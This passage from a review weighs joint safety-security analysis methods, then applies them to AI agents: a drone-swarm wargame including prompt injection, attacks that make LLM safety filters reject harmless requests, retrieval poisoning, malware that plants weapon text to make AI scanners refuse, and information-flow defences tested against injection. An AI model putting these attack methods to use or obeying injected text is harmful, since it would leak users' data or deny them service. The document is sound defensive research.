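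CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) works from diagrams of how people use and misuse a system. Schmittner and others applied both CHASSIS and FMVEA to vehicles. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of the results, CHASSIS suits early design stages and relies heavily on expert knowledge, while FMVEA suits later stages and needs a detailed model of the system. These findings concern when to use each method and don't establish that either one finds dangers that separate analyses miss.

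*A system theoretic approach to cybersecurity risks analysis of passenger autonomous vehicles* (Lee, 2018) compares STPA-Sec and CHASSIS by applying both to a fleet of self-driving cars that receive software updates over the air. STPA-Sec identified additional hazards and led to more effective requirements, which Lee attributes to its ability to find unsafe interactions among people, organisations and machines. CHASSIS was better at tracking information through its life cycle in the system, and Lee recommends adding it to STPA-Sec for that purpose.

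Software updates are a good test for joint analysis because a late patch can be as dangerous as a rushed one. A manufacturer that releases a security patch quickly may not have tested its effect on the brakes, but if it tests for months, the cars remain open to attack. Each of the manufacturer's departments could follow its own rules and still contribute to a crash. STPA-Sec includes these departments in its control structure, so analysts can treat a patch that arrives too early or too late as an unsafe control action.

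But CHASSIS is also a joint method, so Lee's result is evidence only that one joint method finds more than another. It doesn't show that joint analysis finds more than separate but linked safety and security analyses. A safety team using HARA and a security team using TARA might have found the same hazards if they had met regularly.

Lee also checked the results against a past vehicle hack and found that STPA-Sec's recommendations would probably have reduced the risk. This is a better check than most methods have had, but it has two weaknesses. The hack was already public, so knowledge of it could have influenced the analysis. A long list of recommendations will also probably contain something that would have helped against almost any attack, so it would be more informative to know how many recommendations were irrelevant to this one.

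### The airbag on the test bench

Dürrwang and colleagues attacked real hardware to improve penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a finished product as an attacker would. Such tests depend largely on the tester's experience, and a tester who knows little about cars may not know which functions can injure someone.

They therefore gave the testers the results of a safety analysis. Their procedure has four stages:

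1. The safety team identifies hazards in the usual way.
2. For each hazard, the analysts go through a list of ten prompts, such as inserting a message, deleting one, resetting a control unit or triggering a diagnostic function. They record which message or function an attacker could use, in which component, and where the attacker could get in.
3. They turn each threat into an attack tree.
4. They derive a test from each branch of the tree.

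For an airbag, one entry might combine the hazard "the airbag fires without a crash" with the prompt about diagnostic functions and the port that mechanics use. Dürrwang and colleagues applied the procedure to an airbag control unit on a test bench, found a vulnerability and used it to set off the airbags. The vulnerability could cause life-threatening injuries and appeared to exist in several manufacturers' products.

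To keep an airbag from firing by accident, safety engineers may require two independent sensors to agree first. Nigam and colleagues describe this safeguard and warn that an attacker may tamper with the mechanism that compares the sensors. An attacker who can give the firing command directly doesn't have to fool the sensors at all. Excellent protection against faults may therefore do nothing against the attack, which fits the relation of conditional dependency.

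The study offers more support for linked analyses than for a single one. Its procedure keeps the safety team's usual steps and adds one, after which the threats and their severity go to the security team. Dürrwang and colleagues found that STPA-SafeSec met most of their requirements, but they rejected it as rather complex and hard to fit into existing safety work. The study also supports red teaming, because nobody would have known the attack worked if the testers hadn't tried it.

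The airbag test does not show that the hazard list was necessary. An experienced tester would presumably try to fire an airbag unit even without a list. Measuring the list's contribution would have required a second group to test the same unit without the list.

The prompts would need some changes for an AI agent. If the hazard is that private event details are on their way to a stranger, "insertion of message" would lead an analyst to the outsider's invitation, but the prompt suggests a forged or unauthorised message, and the invitation is neither. None of the ten prompts covers a permitted message whose wording changes what the receiver does. The procedure also concentrates on threats to vehicle safety, and Dürrwang and colleagues recommend another method for confidentiality.

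### What the joint models can express

An analyst who finds an interaction also has to record it, so that later designers don't undo the safeguard. Kolb and colleagues modelled the door, or something similar, in each of their 14 methods where possible. Only five can express all four relations:

| Model | Can it express the four relations? | Size of the largest example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees with attacks attached to the failures | No, it shows how attacks cause failures but not how failures help attackers | 8 gates |
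| Attack-fault trees | Yes | 24 gates |
| Boolean driven Markov processes, which add changing states to a tree | Yes | 19 gates |
| Bayesian networks | Yes | 16 nodes |
| Alloy, a language for checking designs | Yes, but without probabilities | 18 inputs and outputs |
| Event-B | Yes, but without probabilities | 6 components |
| STAMP, including STPA-SafeSec | No, although the analysis may reveal conflicts | 10 components |

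The last row matters most to the case for joint analysis. STPA-SafeSec can lead an analyst to an interaction failure. In an example from Kolb and colleagues, someone turns the lock while the door is open, the bolt keeps the door from closing, and a stranger walks in. The lock and the door both work, and the person meant to secure the building. But the finished control structure has no symbol for a conflict between two safeguards, so the analyst has to record it elsewhere.

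Some methods miss how failures and attacks interact because they merge the two too thoroughly. One type of tree treats an attack as just another failure, which lets engineers keep using their existing software. Kolb and colleagues argue that a model needs to distinguish failures from attacks if it is to be used to study conflicts or trade-offs between safety and security. They are responding to the idea, which is close to Leveson's view, that it doesn't matter which of the two caused a disruption. A joint analysis therefore has to record which causes are malicious, even though the losses are the same.

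Separate checks can also reveal a conflict if they use the same model. In Alloy, analysts can describe the door once and check the fire rule and the burglary rule separately. Any change that satisfies one check makes the other fail, unless the analysts assume that the building never burns. The two teams could discover this without merging their work, but they would have to keep a shared description up to date and repeat both checks after every change.

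Kolb and colleagues found no new measures of how strongly safety and security affect each other. They also report that nobody had studied trade-offs between the two, though elsewhere in the survey they say one method does. That method attaches attack trees to a diagram of causes and consequences. They found no large case studies of joint analysis, though there are many for safety or security alone. Their best examples are a medium-sized oil pipeline and an electrical grid. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the system. Ten safeguards form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so a method that works on a door may not be practical for a whole car.

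### Triton

In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the controllers of its safety system, which shuts down the process when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The security company FireEye investigated the attack and named the malware Triton. It could reprogram the safety controllers, so the attackers could have disabled the shutdown, or prevented it while they caused an emergency by other means. Joint analysis should help engineers anticipate this kind of attack.

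The plant survived partly because its controllers had redundant processors that compared their results, a check that engineers had built in to catch failing hardware. When a comparison failed during the attack, the controllers shut down the process, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. Because a measure against faults also helped against an attack, this was a case of reinforcement, though probably an unplanned one.

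Joint analysts had already studied similar dangers. Kolb and colleagues list examples that include a toxic spill at a chemical plant, which researchers modelled in 2009 by attaching attacks to a fault tree, and a pressure vessel, which others modelled in 2015. The 2015 method starts with a fault tree, adds the safety measures, and then adds attacks and security measures. An analyst could have used it to represent an attack on the shutdown system. Stuxnet was also a real precedent, since its first version had manipulated the protection system at Natanz.

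So the type of attack was foreseeable, and engineers had the means to describe it. But no joint analysis of the Saudi plant from before the attack is publicly known, nor is any earlier warning about the route the attackers took. Triton fits easily into STPA-Sec as a case of an adversary changing a controller's algorithm, but this has little value as evidence because the method's categories are broad enough to fit almost any attack after the fact.

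A joint analysis might not have been necessary. The safety controllers had a physical key switch that was set to allow reprogramming, and an ordinary security review could have recommended turning the key and separating the controllers from the rest of the network. A joint analysis would have added a reason to treat this as urgent, since the security team might otherwise have seen one more badly configured device among hundreds. Protection would still have depended on someone at the plant turning the key every day.

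### Who tested the methods

Most of these results come from people with a stake in the method. Friedberg and colleagues developed and tested STPA-SafeSec, Macher and colleagues developed and tested SAHARA, and Dürrwang and colleagues also tested their own procedure. Lee wrote the comparison at MIT, where Leveson works, but did not invent STPA-Sec.

The critics of STPA-Sec also have their own methods to promote. Johnson and Kelly cite an automotive case study by Schmittner, Ma and Puschner in which STPA-Sec proved most useful in the concept phase and insufficient on its own. Schmittner and Ma also helped develop FMVEA, a competing method. Yu and colleagues likewise criticised STPA-Sec while proposing their own extension. Authors know their own method best and may apply it with more care, so a finding that it outperforms a competitor is hard to interpret.

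A broader survey found a similar lack of testing. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille, 2020) reviewed 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 on using models to design for safety and security. Only four covered a system's whole development, and three of those did not evaluate their approach in any application. Three of the 95 concentrated on testing, compared with 33 on requirements.

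None of the comparisons described here was a controlled experiment. In such an experiment, organisers would randomly assign analysts of similar experience to three groups, with the same design and number of hours for each. One group would use a joint method, another would carry out two linked analyses, and the third would attack a working copy of the system. The design would contain known flaws, some of them caused by interactions, and judges who didn't know which group had written which report would count the flaws each group found. They would also count false alarms, because a group that lists every conceivable danger will find all the flaws but give a designer little help.

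Without such an experiment, the case studies support using joint analysis to raise worthwhile questions, such as what stops the turbine if someone controls the software, but they don't justify replacing two competent teams with one.

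## What joint analysis has caught in systems that contain AI

There are fewer published joint analyses of systems that contain AI than of cars and industrial plants. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports that analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI, and cites three studies, all from 2024 or later. Analysts have also applied STPA to narrower AI. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe using it before the first test flight of a large drone flown by neural networks.

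It is hard to judge the quality of a list of hazards until somebody tries to defeat the safeguards based on it. A group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has done this as a paper exercise.

### A wargame over a drone swarm

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, March 2026) reports an exercise that set a team of defenders against a team of attackers. In the scenario, drones watch the perimeter of a military base, and one operator supervises the whole swarm through an AI agent. The operator tells the agent what to achieve, and the agent uses a tool server to direct the drones. A computer vision model reports what the cameras detect, and alerts go back to the operator. The calendar agent has the same basic structure, with a person at the top, tools below, and feedback that strangers can influence.

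The defenders used STPA-Sec in its usual form. The attackers adapted it because they did not know how the defenders had built the system:

| Step | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | List those they must prevent | Choose those they want to cause |
| Control structure | Draw the real system | Work out what any such system would have to do |
| Unsafe control actions | Find commands that could create a hazard | Do the same with incomplete knowledge |
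| Attack scenarios | Find attacks, and prefer safeguards that work against several | Find attacks that should work on many designs, and list what they need to scout first |

The attackers concluded that any such system must plan the mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable and on its route, and recognise what to report. The defenders' design had all five functions, so keeping it secret protected it less than the defenders might have hoped. An outsider could just as easily infer that a calendar agent must read events and write to people.

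Both teams named the same four losses: death or injury, lost equipment, a failed mission and leaked information. This agreement is weak evidence for the method, because a base with drones has few other things to lose. The teams differed more in how they ranked the losses. The defenders put human life first and information last, but the attackers put information first, so a defender who spent money in order of priority would have protected the attackers' top target last.

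The teams also agreed on most of the hazards, but the defenders missed one, a drone becoming uncontrollable. This is surprising because STPA treats safety as a problem of control. The method could easily express the hazard, but following its steps did not lead the defenders to it. The calendar analysis above has a similar gap, since none of its hazards covers an agent that keeps sending email after the user tells it to stop.

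### Twenty-one attacks

The attackers devised 21 attacks, with these results:

- 20 were relevant to the defenders' system.
- The defenders had not anticipated 11.
- 10 succeeded at least partly. Most likely, 3 of these succeeded fully and 7 partly.

Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attacks in more detail. All three are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone gives no alert when an unidentified person is present.

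In one attack, the intruders dress as friendly troops, because a system that guards a base must not raise an alarm about the base's own soldiers. The attack fails because the defenders have planned for their soldiers to wear AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read.

In another scenario, the intruders wear adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to make a vision model misclassify images. The defenders had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images before the model receives them. The teams couldn't determine through analysis alone whether these defenses would be enough, so they concluded that the defenses needed testing.

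The last attack exploited a rule that drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous. The attackers created an ambiguous signal far from the real intrusion, and the drone left its route to investigate. The attack succeeded because the defenders had no safeguard against this.

Prompt injection raises the same difficulty as the patches. The attackers' list includes "prompt injection in physical environment", which presumably means text on a sign that a drone films and the agent then obeys. The wargame could show that such text could reach the agent, but not how the agent would respond.

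### Failures without a broken part

Several attacks on the list are interaction failures. Walsh and colleagues explain the diversion but give only titles for the other three attacks in this table, so the mechanisms listed for those three are plausible interpretations of the titles. The calendar examples are illustrations.

| Attack | How it works | A similar attack on the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
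| Ambiguous signals draw a drone off its route | The drone investigates as it should, which leaves the real intruder unobserved | An outsider sends a stream of clashing invitations, and the agent is still resolving them when the user needs an urgent change |
| Sensor faults trigger fail-safes | A drone lands when its sensors fail, so anyone who can disturb a sensor can ground it | The agent locks the calendar when it finds suspicious text, so an outsider can lock it with one invitation |
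| Alerts overwhelm the operator | Each drone reports correctly, but one person cannot check reports from all of them | The agent asks for approval so often that the user stops reading the requests |
| False positives poison the agent's memory | The agent remembers that alarms from one place were false and discounts the next one | The user dismisses ten harmless warnings about a sender, and the agent learns to trust that sender |

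In each row, the attacker uses a protective measure against the system it protects, so these are cases of antagonism. Adding equipment would not necessarily help, because a second drone that follows the same rule can be diverted along with the first. Another attack on the list does this by triggering an investigation by two drones at once.

Supporters of joint analysis expect it to find exactly such failures. It did help find them in the wargame, but the attackers were the ones who listed them. The defenders had the same method and knew the system better, yet they had no response to the diversion.

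### Two teams with the same method

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks. The defenders in their exercise anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks, but it is hard to say whether that is a good result, because no similar team attempted the same task with an ordinary list of threats.

It would also help to know whether the anticipated attacks failed more often than the others. The totals are consistent with a very favourable result, in which all ten successful attacks were among the eleven that the defenders had not foreseen, and with a poor one, in which the defenders had foreseen most of the successful attacks but failed to stop them.

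Walsh and colleagues also conclude that STPA-Sec leads red teams to consider the whole system and not only its AI model. Their list of attacks partly supports this. Of the 20 attacks they name, only the prompt injection and the poisoned memory clearly target the language model. The others target cameras, satellite navigation, batteries, radio links or the operator. Sinha and colleagues, from the same institute, found that AI red teaming lacked this breadth. But such attacks are easy to think of for drones, and a red team probably wouldn't need systems theory to consider jamming a radio.

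The exercise was a single tabletop game without live attacks, and no team used ordinary red teaming for comparison. The count of 21 also leaves out any attack that neither team imagined, a particular concern when both teams use versions of one method.

The wargame is stronger evidence for adding a second team than for STPA-Sec itself. The people playing attackers found a hazard and 11 attacks that the defenders had missed, and they did not need a working system to do it. The developer of the calendar agent could run a similar exercise before writing any code.

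### Five medical devices

In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) automated much of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers often don't control what these devices connect to, because patients and hospitals add glucose meters, cameras and phones from other companies. Someone who falsifies a glucose meter's readings could make the software recommend the wrong dose of insulin, even though the software works as designed.

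SAMD takes a description of the device and its connections, and then works in three stages:

1. It searches the device's documents for the technologies involved, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system.
2. For each technology, it retrieves up to ten recent entries from a public database of software vulnerabilities. A language model, GPT-4o, selects those that would let an attacker falsify the device's input.
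3. GPT-4o writes an attack scenario for each vulnerability, from scouting the system to the effect on the patient.

The researchers tried SAMD on five devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and flagged 57 as relevant. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 36, and GPT-4o wrote one scenario for each:

| Device | Purpose | Flagged | Confirmed | Scenarios judged correct |
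|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects eye disease in people with diabetes | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Helps select embryos for transfer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

Hallajiyan and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.3% for the scenarios. This is the average of the five percentages, so the single scenario for embryo selection counts as much as the 17 for eye disease. Across all 36 scenarios, 32 were correct, or 89%.

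Two other language models judged the scenarios, and a scenario passed only if both accepted every step. The researchers checked five scenarios, one per device, when choosing which model should write the rest. Language models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two security engineers. To check for missed vulnerabilities, the researchers reviewed a random 22 of the 108 that SAMD had rejected. They found none relevant, but with a sample this small, about a dozen of the 108 could still be relevant.

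Of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities, 14 had no patch yet. SAMD analyzed the eye-disease device in about three minutes, and Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person would take five and a half hours. At that speed, a manufacturer could repeat the analysis every week, which partly answers the complaint that security analyses go out of date too quickly to combine with safety analyses.

SAMD is weaker evidence for joint analysis because it covers only attacks. A worn glucose meter could lead to the same wrong dose, but no stage of the tool checks for that kind of fault. SAMD also instructs GPT-4o to reject vulnerabilities that only interrupt a service. STPA would cover these too, since a patient may need the insulin recommendation that never arrives.

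SAMD also does not address prompt injection. It starts from recorded flaws in particular products, and the malicious calendar invitation works without such a flaw. The researchers did not carry out any of the attacks, so "correct" means that a scenario looked feasible to the judges.

### The tool that analyses hazards

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* comes closer to prompt injection. Its STPA of a hazard-analysis tool listed a tampered system description alongside ordinary lapses, and the hazards on that list led to eight rules. Most of the rules concern record-keeping and quality control, and one requires the tool to treat system descriptions as untrusted input. A single pass through the tool's commands therefore led to safeguards against both carelessness and attack, as supporters of joint analysis would predict.

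It is less clear whether the method would identify the injection if nobody expected it. The researchers repeated the analysis on a second tool, an assistant that reviews and can block code changes. The description of this assistant did not mention prompt injection, but the analysis still concluded that the assistant must treat every change submitted from outside as untrusted data. The analysis covered all eight rules, but the language models that performed it had those rules in their instructions. They showed that they could apply a rule about injection to a new system, which is easier than discovering the need for one.

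In a fairer test, two weaker models analysed the original tool without any rules and still covered six of the eight topics, compared with three when they had the full set of rules. Over three repetitions, the averages were 4.7 without the rules and 3.0 with them. Many of the hazards therefore seem to follow from the tool's design. But a keyword search counted the topics, so a passing mention could score as well as a useful constraint. The totals also don't show whether tampered input was among the topics covered.

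The researchers also tested behaviour with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, including some with instructions injected through the system description. A separate set of 21 rules about how to write an analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight rules made no significant difference. The paper's explanation is that these rules govern matters such as logging, which a single request does not test. This is convincing for logging but less so for injection, which some requests included. A simpler explanation is that the scores were already close to the maximum.

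No practising safety engineers scored the analyses, and no red team attacked the tool for comparison. The analysis also found no new danger, since security researchers had been writing about prompt injection for years before anyone applied STPA to this tool.

### Safety filters that deny service

Many language model systems have a safety filter, often a second model, that blocks harmful requests. Attackers usually try to get a harmful request past the filter, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made filters reject harmless requests.

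In their main scenario, the attacker alters a template, which is standing text that the user's software adds to every request. The attacker might do this through a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a bad template. An automated search finds a short string, often about 30 characters long, that looks like nonsense but causes the filter to classify the whole request as dangerous. From then on, the user's ordinary questions go unanswered. The highest blocking rates were:

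| Target | What the attacker can see | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a separate filter | The filter's internal parameters | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its responses | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, through its own refusals | Only its responses | 53% |
| GPT-4o, through its own refusals | Only its responses | 16% |

These models are old and the rates do not describe current ones, but the conflict behind the rates is more lasting. Zhang and colleagues tried two defences, and both reduced the attack's success. But the filter then recognised fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack. Llama Guard also became more vulnerable to this attack between its first and third versions, which the researchers attribute to developers paying too little attention to false alarms.

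An attacker may not need access to the template to make a model refuse to answer. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes planting documents in a collection that a language model searches for answers. When a user asks about a certain subject, the search returns a planted document whose text triggers the model's safeguards, and the model refuses to answer.

The same could happen to the calendar agent. An outsider sends an invitation whose description asks for help with a weapon. Whenever the user wants to change an appointment, `list_events` returns that description along with the other events, and the filter stops the agent. The user can't move any meetings until someone deletes the invitation by hand. The agent leaks nothing and obeys no hidden instruction, so a red team that counted only leaked appointments would record a successful defence. The STPA table would list the failure as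 an `update_event` command that the agent does not give.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) explains that some filters let actions through unchecked when an overload uses up their computing resources.

Criminals and spies already try to hide malicious code by triggering AI refusals. In June, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* that attackers had added text about nuclear and biological weapons to malicious code so that AI scanners would refuse to examine it. In September, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET describes what the attackers intended but does not report that the trick worked on a scanner.

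Such tricks sometimes work. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traced 84 malware samples that contained text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques turned the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers more than refusals, because some samples instead tell the model that the file is harmless.

A company that uses such a scanner must decide what to do with files the scanner refuses to judge. Letting them through can let malware in, but blocking them means that anyone who can add a comment to a harmless program can have it blocked. The choice is like deciding whether a door should lock or open when its power fails. Sending every refused file to a human reviewer avoids both outcomes until an attacker submits thousands of them, which puts the reviewer in the same position as the drone operator.

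STPA is well suited to finding this problem, because its first guiding question is what happens if a controller does not give a command. But Zhang and colleagues found it first through a security test, without a hazard analysis. They started from jailbreaks and asked whether attackers could also exploit a filter's false alarms. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* still called the approach novel in May 2025, and no earlier joint analysis appears to have described it.

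### Has joint analysis found an injection that red teams missed?

No published study shows that joint analysis catches hazards that red teams miss. The drone wargame had no ordinary red team for comparison, and its prompt injection came from the attackers' side. The injection in the analysis of the hazard-analysis tool was already known. Harguess doesn't compare his results for military AI with those of a red team. The blocked requests are the clearest example of a new interaction failure specific to language models, but testers found it first.

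However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities and that systems with several agents are particularly difficult to test. Joint analysis probably has its best chance of finding what red teams miss in these multi-agent systems. In the earlier invoice example, an analyst could spot the incomplete handover between agents in a diagram, whereas a tester would have to find the right sequence of messages to expose it.

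A company could check at little cost whether joint analysis finds prompt injections that red-teaming misses. It would take an agent that its red team had already tested and give the design, but not the test report, to a group of STPA-Sec analysts. The red team would then try every injection on the analysts' list that was missing from its own report. If any of them worked, that would be the first documented case of joint analysis finding an injection that a red team had missed.

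## Do the resulting safeguards hold against an attacker?

Identifying a possible injection through analysis helps only if the developer can then stop it. STPA produces constraints, but a language model can violate constraints it is given. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose turning the constraints into rules that a separate program enforces, and they work through an example with their calendar agent.

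### From values to rules

The analysts first list the stakeholders, here the user and the other people invited to an event. They ask what each stakeholder values and treat the opposite of each value as a loss. For each loss that matters enough, they look for behaviour that could cause it and write a requirement. Finally, they restate the requirement as rules a program can check about which data may reach which tool and in what order the agent may call its tools.

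| Step | Privacy | Timely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The user wants private matters to stay private | Participants want to hear about changes in time |
| Loss | Private information leaks | Participants learn of a change too late |
| Requirement | Notices contain only the essential details of the event, and no private reasons unless the user authorises them | After changing an event, the agent promptly tells all the other participants |
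| Rule | Event details, and anything derived from them, are private to the participants. No `send_email` call may include data that the recipient may not see | One `send_email` to every participant directly follows each `update_event` |

The privacy rule would stop both leaks of the medical appointment, because Bob does not take part in that appointment and the outsider takes part only in the meeting that the malicious invitation announces. The rule about notices is weaker against an attacker. If an invitation tells the agent to move the user's meeting with a client, the agent can do so and still satisfy the rule by emailing everyone afterward. The STPA table for this agent lists that unsafe control action, but neither rule covers it.

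Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers:

- **Block:** The program refuses to pass private event details to `send_email`.
- **Require:** After each `update_event`, the agent must email every participant once.
- **Allow:** The first such email to each participant needs no approval from the user.
- **Confirm:** The user decides whether an email may include private information.

The tiers can conflict. A cautious developer could block all email once the agent has called `list_events`, an option that Doshi and colleagues mention. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so the block would also stop the notices it must send after moving a meeting. One way to avoid this would be to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes.

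The program also needs information about which data is private. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that includes only a few optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to supply labels for its capabilities (such as reading or writing), the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. If a tool could not determine whether an event contained personal information, the program would prompt the user.

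### What the check in Alloy proves

Doshi and colleagues described the tools, labels and rules in Alloy, a language for checking designs. Its analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length and reports any that reaches a forbidden state. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that put private data in an external email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify the participants.

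Up to that length, the result covers every order of tool calls that the model can represent, which no red team could achieve by trying attacks. But the check would miss a leak that needs more steps. It also assumes that the labels are correct, that the developer knows all the tools and that every call passes through the program. If the calendar labels the medical appointment as public, the check still passes and the appointment still leaks. User confirmation counts as a mitigation in the model, so a careless click can release private data without counting as a violation. The result also applies only to this agent's narrow task.

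Doshi and colleagues did not test a running agent, and they have yet to build the program that would enforce the rules, which they list as future work. Others have since built similar parts. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that carry labels and policies in MCP's metadata, including experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding assistant. GitHub's tool server can now label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This is a sensible default, but if a colleague pasted a stranger's text into a private repository, the server would label that text as trusted.

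*Sapien* (2026) enforces policies across a series of tool calls by converting each policy into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the stage a task has reached. After `update_event`, such a machine could block every call except the notices to participants. It couldn't make the model write those notices, so a developer who needs them to go out might have an ordinary program send them.

### Tracking where information comes from

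Enforcing the privacy rule requires information-flow control. Every item of data carries labels, and anything the agent derives from several items inherits their combined restrictions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. One lists who may read an item. If only the user may read the medical appointment, while the user and Bob may both read the work meeting, then a text based on both has these permitted readers:

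{user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

The agent can't send that text to Bob, whatever its wording or language. The other label records whether an outsider could have written the item, and a single untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

Before each tool call, a program can apply two policies. The first allows an important action only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. The second allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Microsoft system that allows a message if it satisfies either policy. This makes sense against attackers, since a disclosure that no untrusted text influenced is presumably intentional. But if every entry in the calendar came from a trusted source, the agent could still tell Bob about the medical appointment by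 mistake. Doshi and colleagues' rule would prevent this because it always applies the second policy. An analyst who considered only attacks would have had little reason to choose this stricter rule.

Under the first policy, an agent could do very little after reading one stranger's email. Fides, the system Costa and colleagues built, therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading it. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, because a plain yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

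CaMeL also uses two models. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one plans the task from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. An interpreter tracks where data came from and checks each tool call against the policy before it runs. Kolluri and colleagues note that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, which is awkward for an agent that has to react to clashes.

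### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injected instructions in simulated everyday tasks. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded, compared with 21 against Fides with its policies switched off and none with them on. The test favoured Fides because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a real developer wouldn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

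The protection cost many ordinary tasks:

| Tasks | Completed by an ordinary agent | Completed by Fides with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures were intentional. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

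Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons exaggerate how much safeguards limit an agent, because in practice an ordinary agent has to ask the user before each important action. In their tests, an ordinary agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of tasks without any human approval, while their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia builds on Fides and gives the model the policies that apply, so that it can plan around them.

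Newer models resist ordinary injections well even without such systems. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.2% of ordinary injections succeeded against an agent built on GPT-5.2. The paper then tested a newer kind of attack, which makes an outsider's text look like trusted data, such as the name of a message's sender, instead of giving the model orders. This attack succeeded 49.1% of the time.

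| Safeguard | New attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training alone | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes that mark genuine data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tools and their inputs | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

This attack also threatens one of the safeguards suggested for the calendar agent, which was to rely on the calendar's own record of Bob's acceptance so that a false note would not work. The model could now mistake the note for the record. The safeguard would hold only if an ordinary program read the record and passed the answer on.

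In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of the new attacks succeeded. Choi and colleagues found a bug that removed the "untrusted" label when the second model extracted a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies other gaps. Suppose a public note reads "busy with a doctor", and a program changes it to "free" only if the user has no medical appointment. CaMeL restricts the note only if the program changes it. If the user does have an appointment, the note stays public, which reveals the appointment.

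Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs about how labels follow data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and CaMeL completed half as many with them on.

Agents may be losing fewer tasks to these safeguards. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole plan against the rules before the first tool call. If the system blocks an action later, the plan helps the agent find a permitted alternative. Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best competing systems and never violated a policy. That result covers only written policies, so breaking an unwritten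 rule about client meetings would not have counted as a violation.

### Harm in the text itself

Suppose the user gets the calendar agent to write a threat by saying it is a line from a play, then copies the text and sends it from a private phone. The agent has called no tool, so a flow rule has nothing to block. Developers have to rely on trained refusals and on classifiers that inspect requests or answers, and these only make harm less likely.

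| Hazard | Rules on data flow | Classifiers and trained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| An invitation makes the agent send out private events | Block it if the labels are correct | Make it less likely |
| The agent mentions the medical appointment to Bob by mistake | Block it if the rule also applies when no attacker is involved | May catch it |
| A stranger's email makes the agent's summary false | Block it only if they forbid all untrusted text in the summary | May catch it |
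| The agent emails the user's threat to a colleague | Usually allow it, because the user is trusted | The main safeguard, unless the agent can send only fixed messages |
| The agent writes a threat and the user sends it | Have nothing to block | The only technical safeguard in the agent |

The gaps in the second column follow from the designers' assumptions. Kolluri and colleagues treat the user and the tools as trusted, so they exclude jailbreaks, direct prompt injection and malicious tool descriptions.

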